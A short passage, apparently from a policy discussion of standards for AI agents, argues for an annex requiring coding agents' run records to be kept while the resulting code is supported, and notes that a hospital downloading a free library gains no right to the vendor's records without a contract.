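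A standard may need some annexes for kinds of agent as well as for sectors. For example, a fault in code may surface years after a coding agent wrote it, whether the customer is a hospital or a broker. A sensible rule would be to keep the record of a run for as long as the company supports the resulting code. That rule belongs in an annex that covers coding agents in every industry.

No annex would give the hospital a right to see the software company's records, because the clause gives each organisation duties only to its own investigators. The hospital would need a contract with the company, and may not have one if it downloaded the library for free.
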